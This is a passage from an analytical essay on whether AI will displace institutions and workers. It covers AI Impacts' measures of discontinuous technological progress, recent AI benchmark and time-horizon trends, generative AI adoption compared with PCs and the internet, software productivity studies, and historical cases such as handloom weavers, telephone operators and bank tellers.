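| Chegg and ChatGPT | Nearly | Yes | Yes |

Free online courses suggest that easy switching is not enough if the new product lacks something people need, such as a degree that employers recognise. Nuclear power failed because, although it could do the same job as coal, it never became cheap enough to justify Strauss's promise. These patterns are plausible, but they come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, so they still need testing on cases chosen differently.

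To find the true rate of displacement, a researcher would have to select forecasts before looking at how they turned out. The researcher could read every issue of several trade journals from years such as 1900, 1930 and 1960, and list each claim that a technology would replace a named institution. Two people unaware of the study's purpose could then judge what had happened after 20 and 50 years, using a definition of displacement fixed in advance. If the true rate was 10%, a sample of 100 independent cases would have a typical error of about three percentage points, which is accurate enough to rule out a rate of 91%. The sample would miss institutions that fell without anyone predicting it, so the researcher would also need to sample from the institutions that existed in those years.

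The closest existing study, Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), covers forecasts of inventions. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright had a panel judge the entire list, so nobody could pick only the hits or the misses. The panel decided that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Forecasts that a technology will displace an institution should come true less often than forecasts that it will exist, because an invention can work well without displacing an institution.

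## Whether technologies advance in sudden jumps

A forecast that AI will displace a profession should also estimate how much warning people will get, which depends partly on whether AI improves steadily or in jumps. Makers of 8-inch disk drives had years of warning because smaller drives improved steadily. Steady progress can give people time to retrain staff or change an institution's rules, but a jump may leave them none.

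The research group AI Impacts collected past jumps in technology to help judge whether AI will advance in one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) argues that advanced AI is more likely to come sooner than predicted, shift power and be dangerous if it arrives in a jump. Researchers would then learn less from extending present trends, and should put more effort into preparing and looking for warning signs.

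### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts calls a jump a *discontinuity* and sizes it by how many years early the progress came:

D = (new record − old record) / r − t

where r is the average progress per year up to the old record, and t is the number of years between the two records. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* applies this to the Royal Navy's largest warships. The record in 1786 was 2,175 tons, by an old measure of cargo capacity, and it had grown by about 4.38 tons a year since 1637. The *Ville de Paris* raised it to 2,351 tons in 1795, so

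D = (2,351 − 2,175) / 4.38 − 9 ≈ 31 years

If a measure grows by a steady percentage instead, the researchers compare percentages. AI Impacts (2019) points out that, because the method subtracts the waiting time, a century without progress followed by a century's worth in one day doesn't count as a jump. That day's progress would still surprise everyone who had planned on the standstill continuing.

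*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends, or 38 by the project's final count. Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at once in at least one trend, and five brought between ten years and a century. Another 48 looked like jumps of at least ten years' progress, but the earlier record was too short or too uneven for Grace to be sure.

About a third of the trends contained a clear jump of more than a century of progress. The share for technologies in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked for abrupt cases by offering a bounty for suggestions and searching the web for steep graphs. Grace also says much of the data is at least somewhat unreliable, though she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the clear jumps.

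Some famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin put American deaths from syphilis less than ten years ahead of their trend, partly because an earlier drug was already working. After the printing press arrived, European book production doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, and this faster growth mattered more than any single jump. In a quick count, Grace found that 15 of the trends had a sharp change of pace at some point, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the count holds up, a jump is often the start of a faster trend, and people should expect more to follow.

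### What produced the jumps

Steady progress can cause a jump when it crosses a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes became faster every few years, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, in a converted bomber that averaged 106 knots (about 122 miles an hour). AI Impacts, using speed records it has not verified, calculates that their flight was 351 years ahead of the trend set by ships.

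Someone who watched both trends could have predicted this jump. The jump made by the intercontinental missile in 1957 was also predictable. An unpowered missile must travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean, so the first one to succeed was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. The 1919 flight took a long time to affect the shipping lines, which carried most transatlantic passengers until the late 1950s.

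Advances that rely on a new physical effect come with less warning. For about a thousand years, the best explosives were between half and twice as strong as the same weight of TNT. The plutonium bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as strong. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and attributes it to the enormous difference between the energy in atomic nuclei and the energy in chemical bonds. High-temperature superconductors are a milder example. Physicists had thought that no material could carry electricity without resistance at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, but in 1987 a new kind of ceramic did so at more than 90.

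Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power suddenly cheaper. Early bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton, not counting the other parts of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for every small improvement. That is plausible, but a smooth cost trend would have given generals little idea of how the bomb would change war.

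A single oversized project can also cause a jump. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, measured 22,990 tons, about six times as much as the navy's largest ship. At the average growth rate since 1637, 0.43% a year, ships would have taken another 416 years to get that big. But the growth rate had been rising, and on the kind of accelerating curve that Roodman fitted to the world economy, the ship was only 11 years early. *Discontinuity from the SS Great Eastern* (Sempere, 2019) uses length instead of tonnage and finds that the ship was about 40 years early. The size of a jump therefore depends heavily on the measure and on the curve that researchers think would have continued.

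The ship's owners expected its first American venture to bring in $700,000, but it brought in $120,000. Nobody built a longer ship for four decades. An AI company could make a similar jump by spending far more on one model than it could recover from customers, and the model might have little effect.

### AI on the same scale

AI had not made a large jump by this measure when AI Impacts looked. The rating of the best chess program was never ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. The neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 cut the winning error rate by 10.5 percentage points, after a fall of 2.4 points the year before. At the previous year's rate, that was 4.4 years of progress in one year, so it came about 3.4 years early, though the earlier trend covered only two years.

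More recent models have also been fairly close to their trend on broad measures. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many *benchmarks*, or standard tests, into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In one analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. In another, it counted only *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before they answer, and found that the best score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. This looks more like the change of pace after the printing press than like the 1919 flight.

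The newest results are above the line. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and *The Epoch Brief* gives it a record score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A line that starts from the first reasoning model's 136.6 and rises by 14 points a year would have reached about 167 by then. Fable 5.2 was about six months early, a tiny lead compared with that of the *Great Eastern*, but one that could matter to a company planning its next product. Part of the gap may be error, since Epoch's range for the first reasoning model covers five points, or more than four months of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry) also describes a new way of calculating the index, so older and newer scores may not match exactly.

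Progress looks very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) records 30.2% for that model, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) records 62.7% for Astra. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the task. The difference between Astra's two scores reflects the change in software, not progress over time.

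On a broader index, Astra scored only 6 points higher than its predecessor and tied for first place at 53 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By November, Fable 5.2 led that index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A rise of 12 points in about two months is quick, provided that Artificial Analysis did not change the index in between. The contrast with ARC-AGI-3 fits the pattern in AI Impacts' older cases, where single features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend and all other measures had 0.7.

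### How a score can jump when ability does not

A test scored from 0 to 100% can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model's chance of solving a typical problem is

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

where a is the model's ability compared with the difficulty of the test. The next table shows what happens if ability rises by two units every six months.

| Months | Ability (a) | Score | Gain in percentage points |
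|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | |
| 6 | −4 | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| 12 | −2 | 11.9% | 10.1 |
| 18 | 0 | 50.0% | 38.1 |
| 24 | 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 30 | 4 | 98.2% | 10.1 |

For the first six months the model seems to make no progress, and a year later its score is rising by 38 points at a time.

The same formula converts the ARC-AGI-3 scores back into abilities of about −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July and 0.5 in early September, a rise of roughly one unit a month throughout. The leap in scores is therefore consistent with steady, though remarkably fast, progress. Three scores cannot prove this, especially since small differences near 0% change the ability estimates a good deal. The formula is even less useful near 100%, because Astra's change of software would count for more than six months of progress by every company. Nobody had the test before 2026, so there is also no earlier trend to compare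 with.

An employer may still experience gradual improvement in AI as a jump. If a job takes 20 steps and an AI system gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Only the more accurate system is good enough to use, much as only the later aeroplanes could cross the Atlantic.

METR's *time horizon*, which isn't capped at 100%, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and finds that it has doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. At that doubling rate, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress.

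METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimates the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the current tasks are too short. A jump beyond that point could go unnoticed, or a few lucky results on the longest tasks could look like a jump.

These figures also show a weakness in measuring jumps by years of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at about four months, so a ten-year jump would require a single release to double the time horizon 30 times, multiplying it by a billion. AI could therefore hardly ever make a "substantial" jump by AI Impacts' definition, however disruptive it was. Even if the trend stayed perfectly smooth, a hospital that needs three years to change its procedures would face nine doublings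 in that time, a 512-fold increase, so its managers could see the change coming and still respond too slowly.

### What would settle the point

To count jumps fairly, researchers have to choose cases without regard to their outcome. The same is true of counting displacements. Grace would like to see a more random sample of trends.

For AI, the best evidence would come from measures that have a long record and on which scores are far from both the minimum and the maximum. Researchers could run older models on each new test to give it a trend from the start, and METR could add tasks that take people weeks. Another candidate is *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models in pretraining has improved over time, and has asked other companies to do the same.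 Perplexity changes smoothly enough to reveal small departures from a trend, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job. To forecast what happens to a profession, it would be more useful to track the cost of getting a real piece of its work done to an acceptable standard.

The Epoch index could show within a year whether AI capabilities have jumped. If the best score returns to the old trend line, which rises 14 points a year, it will be about 181 in November 2027, and Fable 5.2's lead will look like noise or a brief advantage. A score near 188 would mean AI had jumped ahead by six months and then continued at its old pace. A score well above 190 would point to a faster trend that began around the time of Fable 5.2. Because a single score can be off by several points, the comparison should use several models from different companies.

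## How fast AI is being adopted compared with earlier technologies

In spring 2026, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request), according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20% of American firms used AI between December and early May. These figures measure different things, so adoption can seem record-fast by the first and slow by the second.

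### The S-shaped curve

The share of people who use a successful technology usually follows an S-curve, with a slow start before the rapid growth. One explanation is that people learn about a technology from those who already use it, so it spreads fastest when there are plenty of users and plenty of people left to persuade. Another is that people gain different amounts from it, and more of them find it worthwhile as it gets cheaper or better, as farmers did with tractors. The usual formula is

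F = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where F is the share of people using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the speed and m is the date when half the eventual users have it. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years.

FRED's series for generative AI rises from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Curves with quite different ceilings pass through both points:

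| Second quarter of | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 80% | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 52% | 53% | 52% |
| 2027 | 71% | 69% | |
| 2030 | 89% | 78% | |

It would be hard to tell the two curves apart using survey data before 2028. The first curve also implies that 10% of adults were using generative AI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT existed, so actual adoption must have risen much more steeply at the start.

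Curves like these count users, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as much as a programmer who works with one all day. Economists call the number of users the *extensive margin* and how much they use the technology the *intensive margin*. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies don't follow the standard S-curve when the measure includes how much people use them. Telephone calls, for instance, can keep increasing after every household has a telephone.

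The historical data on electric motors measure intensity of use, as the motors' share of factory power. A fairer comparison for AI is the share of working hours in which people use it, which was about 6% in spring 2026. Comparing the motors' share with the 62% of adults who use AI is misleading because that figure doesn't measure how much they use it.

### How long countries waited for earlier technologies

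Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. These lags end when a technology first arrives in a country, and most of the population may wait much longer to use it.

Some of the apparent shortening could be due to when the records end. If they stop in 2000, a technology invented in 1975 cannot show a lag of more than 25 years, and countries that have not yet adopted it drop out of the average unless researchers correct for this. But Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found a similar pattern in another measure. Gaps between countries in their use of technologies closed three times as fast for those developed since 1925 as for older ones.

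A technology can reach a country early and still be used little there. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* plots landline calls relative to the size of the economy in six countries, from the United States to Burkina Faso. The lines look like copies of one curve, shifted right where telephones arrived later and down where people used them less. The 2022 version of *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* applies this distinction between arrival and use to 25 technologies in 139 countries. In an earlier version, Comin and Mestieri (2013) concluded that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how long technologies took to arrive but widened in how much people used them. AI could repeat this pattern, since a chatbot can reach almost any country with internet access within months, but how much people do with it depends on their work, language and income.

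### Three starting dates for AI

Comin and Hobijn count from a technology's invention, and people disagree about when anyone invented AI. The choice changes its apparent speed about twentyfold.

| Starting date | What happened | Years until spring 2026 | Average rise per year to reach 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | AI research began | 70 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 2012 | A neural network won the ImageNet contest | 14 | 4.4 points |
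| 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | 3.5 | 18 points |

AI researchers in 1956 had a goal rather than a product, so 1956 is too early a starting date. Counting from then makes AI look slower than the average technology in Comin and Hobijn's data. By the same standard, the personal computer began at the latest with the electronic computers of the 1940s. The 62% is too low for a count that starts in 2012, because neural networks were soon translating web pages and recognising speech on telephones, and most of the people who relied on them would not have told a survey that they used AI.

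Measuring AI adoption from 2022 is best for comparing how fast people take up a usable product, provided that adoption of the other technologies is also measured from when they became usable products. Because that starting date leaves out decades of research, it is a poor basis for estimating how long a laboratory idea takes to change the economy.

### AI, personal computers and the internet at the same age

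Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, measure each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT. They chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. Their AI figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of American adults that copies the wording of the government's 1984 questions about computers. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports the survey's newer results for work.

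| Technology and date | Age in years | Adults using it at all | Workers using it for their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1984 | 3 | 20% | 25% |
| Internet, 1997 | 2 | 20% | Not known |
| Internet, 2002 | 7 | 60% | Not known |
| Generative AI, August 2024 | Almost 2 | 45% | 33% |
| Generative AI, May 2026 | 3.5 | 62% | 45% |

Generative AI took three and a half years to reach the level of adoption that the internet reached in about seven. It took until 1993, twelve years after the IBM PC was released, for about 47% of American workers to use a computer at work, according to *Computing Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1998).

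The comparison at work is less secure than it looks in the table. In the February 2025 draft of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick and colleagues put overall use in late 2024 at 39% and concluded that AI was spreading at work about as fast as the PC had. In the published version, they raised the figure to 45% and concluded that AI was spreading faster. The PC's start date is also debatable, since three popular home computers went on sale in 1977. Counting from then, computers took seven years to reach a quarter of workers. The 1984 question covered any computer, so it probably counted clerks at mainframe terminals, some of whom had been using them before the IBM PC existed. Using the earlier start date or excluding those clerks would make the PC's spread slower and AI's lead larger.

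AI's lead over the computer is easiest to explain outside work, where 34% of adults were using generative AI in the draft's figures and only 5% had used a computer in 1984. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine first. AI could spread this fast because computers and the internet were already widespread, so people needed only a free account and a device they already owned.

### Users and revenue

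OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and more than 900 million in February 2026. Outsiders have not audited either count.

Revenue has grown faster still, though the newest figures come from unnamed sources. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, more than three times its level at the end of 2025 (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These are unaudited *run rates*, which multiply a recent month's sales by twelve, so they exceed what a growing company has earned over the past year. If a run rate climbs evenly from $20 billion to $70 billion in a year, the company takes in about $45 billion during that year.

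Revenue can also rise steeply without many new customers. At one software company, spending on a single AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At the April rate, one developer brings in as much revenue as 43 people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot. Rapid revenue growth is therefore good evidence that some people find AI very valuable, but weak evidence that it has spread through most trades.

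### Wide but shallow use

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* compares three measures from the same survey:

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all working hours that AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all working hours that AI saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

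About three-quarters of the growth in AI-assisted hours came from more people using AI. If users work average hours, the average user had AI's help for about 15% of the work week at the start of the period and 16% at the end.

AI use is also limited within most occupations. The working paper *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI for something. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by a majority of the workers who perform them, and the share did not exceed 70% for any task. One common measure of exposure to AI would put use among medical secretaries at 61%, but it was 17%, perhaps because they handle private records.

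People may use AI for more tasks as they gain experience with it. Those who had used generative AI for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks than newer users did, although people who find many uses for AI are also more likely to have kept using it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, reports that nearly 90% of users use AI every week but only a quarter use it daily. Whether use at work is rising is somewhat uncertain, because one of the three surveys the lab follows shows a fall. The polling company Gallup found that half of American employees used AI at work in February 2026, but only 28% did so daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

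### What firms report

The Census Bureau's survey of businesses gives the lowest figures, partly because of how its questions are worded. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". A restaurant that used a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably say no. The survey now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the old and new figures are not directly comparable. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old question. Under the new one, the share was about 18% at the end of 2025. TechInformed, citing a government working paper, puts it at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026.

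At the end of 2025 about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work, and a survey of senior managers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, TechInformed reports. The figures differ partly because the first counts people who use AI and the second counts people whose employer has adopted it. For example, an economy might have nine firms with five employees each and one with 255. If only the large firm has adopted AI, and 40% of its staff use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 85% of workers are at a firm that has, and 34% of workers use it.

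Firm size explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights each firm by its employees and still finds adoption of only 32%. The rest probably comes from how the survey questions are worded and who answers them. An owner may not know that an employee uses a chatbot, and a senior manager may overstate the firm's AI use to make it sound modern.

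Executives in seven countries told researchers in mid-2026 that they expected only a net 4% of firms to start using AI over the next three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In 2023, firms overestimated how many would be using AI six months later, but by late 2025 their forecasts had become accurate.

AI's effect on earnings has grown even more slowly than its adoption. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Because of the J-curve, this flat share is weak evidence for either view.

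### Software as the leading case

Software is the best place to look for complementary changes like those electricity needed, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. A programmer saves each set of changes as a *commit*, then bundles finished work into a *pull request* for colleagues to review. The team eventually publishes a *release*, a version that people can install.

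*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with non-adopters from the same period could mislead, because many apparent non-adopters were using AI privately. The next table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from ones that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

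| Stage | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Separate projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% rise in commits thus shrank to a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still have to review, combine and publish the code. In their model, AI's output and human effort are very poor substitutes for each other. A one-stage version, with equal weights chosen for simplicity, is

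Y = (0.5A^(−3) + 0.5H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where Y is finished software, A is the supply of code and H is human effort at the next stage. All three start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of it raises output by only 26%. Doubling both the code and the human effort doubles output.

AI appears to have changed less for app users than for programmers. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of newly launched apps did not rise in any of them. The added apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

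The design can show where gains shrink along the chain, across many developers. It measures the size of the gains less reliably, because people may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to tools without AI. They could not see most software that companies write for their own use, and releases may lag behind code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) used a different method and estimated a much smaller effect. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of functions in the programming language Python in the United States, and that this had raised code contributions by 3.6%.

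*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to each double their completed pull requests within a year. The study compares developers' output before and after they adopted AI, and controls for trends that affected everyone by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

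Little changed when the order went out, but the company reached its target after ten months, when the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept rising with practice. After allowing for changes across the company, He and colleagues attribute a 46% increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave estimates of only about 14 to 18%, though these probably understate an effect that grows with use. In code begun before 2022, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

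Code review changed more than code writing did. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company responded by giving much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests covered by automated checks rose from 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, but this measure would miss defects that take longer to appear.

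This design follows the same people through a reorganisation, which Demirer and colleagues could not do. But it covers one company with unlimited AI budgets, so He and colleagues call their results an upper bound for the industry. It also measures work only up to the pull request, so it doesn't show whether customers got anything better.

The two studies partly support the view that change will be slow, because faster coding alone produced little finished software. But the company rebuilt its review process within a year, partly by using AI to do the reviews, whereas factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors. However, software was always likely to be the easiest case.

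### Figures that would favour each view

The number of people who use AI can no longer show which of the two views is right. Narayanan and Kapoor expect individuals to try AI long before organisations adapt to it, so even 90% of adults using it would be consistent with their view. Measures of how deeply people use AI and of finished output are better tests. The thresholds below are judgement calls, and results between them would not settle the question.

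| Measure | Latest figure | Favours the slow view by mid-2028 | Favours the fast view by mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours that AI assists | 6.3% | Under 10% | Over 20% |
| American firms using AI | Just over 21% | Under 35% | Over 60% |
| Firms reporting an effect on operating profit | 37% | Under 45% | Over 60% |
| Increase in releases after developers adopt AI | 30% | Under 50% | Over 100% |

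If assisted hours keep growing as they have since 2024, they will reach about 9 or 10% by mid-2028, so reaching 20% by then would require a sharp acceleration. The last row matters most for the argument about reorganisation. If releases begin to keep pace with commits, AI will have started to remove the human bottlenecks as well as speed up the coding. To find out, someone would have to repeat Demirer and colleagues' study with newer data, and the Census Bureau would have to keep the wording of its question unchanged.

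## What happened to displaced workers and institutions

A firm can prosper after replacing its workers with machines, even if the workers do not. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, got rid of nearly all its local operators and remained one of the country's largest companies. Understanding the effects of displacement therefore requires following the people as well as the institution. The table compares four trades to working horses.

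| What machines took over | How long it took | Who lost most | What absorbed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying books by hand | About 50 years | Copyists, and the Church as judge of what people read | Printing, clerical work, teaching handwriting |
| Weaving cotton by hand | About 40 years | Weavers who stayed in the trade | Very little at first |
| Connecting telephone calls | One night in many towns, 59 years across AT&T | Operators over 25 | Office and restaurant work, mainly for younger women |
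| Handing out cash in banks | About 40 years with little loss, then a steep decline | Tellers since about 2010 | More bank branches, for a time |
| Pulling ploughs and wagons | About 45 years | Horses and mules | Nothing |

### Scribes and the Church

Some copyists benefited from printing. Peter Schoeffer copied manuscripts in Paris as a young man, then worked for Gutenberg and became one of Europe's leading printers. Early printed books still needed initials and headings painted in by hand, and merchants and governments kept hiring clerks. Nobody counted how many copyists found such work, so Schoeffer may have been unusually lucky.

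Historians disagree about what the press did to the Church. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that print fixed texts in identical copies, so scholars in different cities could compare and correct the same page, and the authorities could no longer suppress a book by burning a few manuscripts. Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were neither fixed nor reliable. By his account, unauthorised texts of Luther's German Bible outnumbered authorised ones by about ninety to one. He argued that readers came to trust print only after printers, booksellers and learned societies had spent generations building ways to vouch for it.

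Both accounts agree that the Church lost control of texts, but Johns's gives people's choices a larger role in determining who gained it. The Church adapted by printing its own service books and issuing an index of forbidden books in 1559. It lost its monopoly in much of Europe but survived as an institution.

Cities with presses seem to have gained. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Jeremiah Dittmar found that cities where printers had set up by 1500 grew by about 60 percentage points more over the next century than similar cities without a press. Printers might have chosen promising places, so Dittmar also compared cities by their distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, and found a similar effect. We can't tell from city populations whether the copyists shared in the gains.

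### Handloom weavers

Mechanisation at first benefited Britain's handloom weavers. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the 1780s, and manufacturers needed more people to weave it. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2017) estimates that the number of British handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Between 1793 and 1817, weavers earned nearly twice what they otherwise would have because their skill was scarce.

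Hand weavers' high earnings made even a slow power loom worth using. William Horrocks's power loom, patented in 1802, passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute on average, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It could compete because it ran longer hours, its operators were women on lower pay, and another new machine prepared the thread. Allen calculates that if weavers had still earned what they did around 1770, relative to building labourers, a power loom would have needed to make about 70 passes a minute to compete. Linen weavers in Ulster, who were much cheaper to employ, kept their handlooms until the famine of the 1840s reduced the number of workers and wages rose.

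Handloom weavers' wages collapsed before most of their jobs disappeared. The number of weavers fell by only 5% between 1820 and 1832, so employment figures alone would not have shown the first decade of damage. The number then fell from 188,000 in 1835 to 60,000 in 1845. By the middle of the century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three or four times as much as a hand weaver.

British wages in general began to rise around the 1840s, and Allen presumes that new and more productive jobs were the immediate cause. He does not trace where individual weavers went. A weaver who was 30 when pay collapsed would have been about 50 when wages began to rise, so the increase mostly helped other people.

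### Telephone operators and AT&T

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible connections, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million, so operators became slow and expensive in large cities. An automatic switch existed by 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919 or replace its last local operators until 1978.

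Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the early delay to how much of AT&T's business depended on its operators, who made up over half of its workforce. The company had built its prices, billing, equipment and customer service around them, and had to change these before automation would pay. The rest of the conversion was then slow because small towns had too few connections to gain much from the machines. The episode supports the view that AI will spread slowly, since automating even one narrow task took decades. It also shows that workers can lose their jobs very suddenly even after a long delay.

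Similar towns switched to dial telephones at different times, which makes the effects on workers easier to measure. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared more than 2,800 small and medium-sized American cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Women often changed their surnames when they married, so the study used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next.

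After a city converted to dial telephone service, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80%. Women who were already operators before the change were worse off ten years later than operators in cities that had not converted. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Those of any age who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less, and about one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the conversion.

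Women who reached working age after the conversion were as likely to have a job as those who had reached it before. More of them became typists and secretaries or worked in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that they displaced other groups or that wages fell much, though wage records from the time are limited. Most of the additional secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers had found new uses for the available workers. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places that the Great Depression had hit hard, so it depended on local demand for workers.

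### Bank tellers

Cash machines are the usual example of automation that did not destroy jobs. James Bessen explained why in *Learning by Doing* (2015). The average American city branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004, so branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them. On those figures, the number of tellers in city branches would have changed by a factor of

(13 / 20) × 1.43 = 0.93

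so the new branches made up for most of the loss. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and accounts. Cheaper branches were not the only reason for the expansion, since American states had also relaxed their limits on where banks could open.

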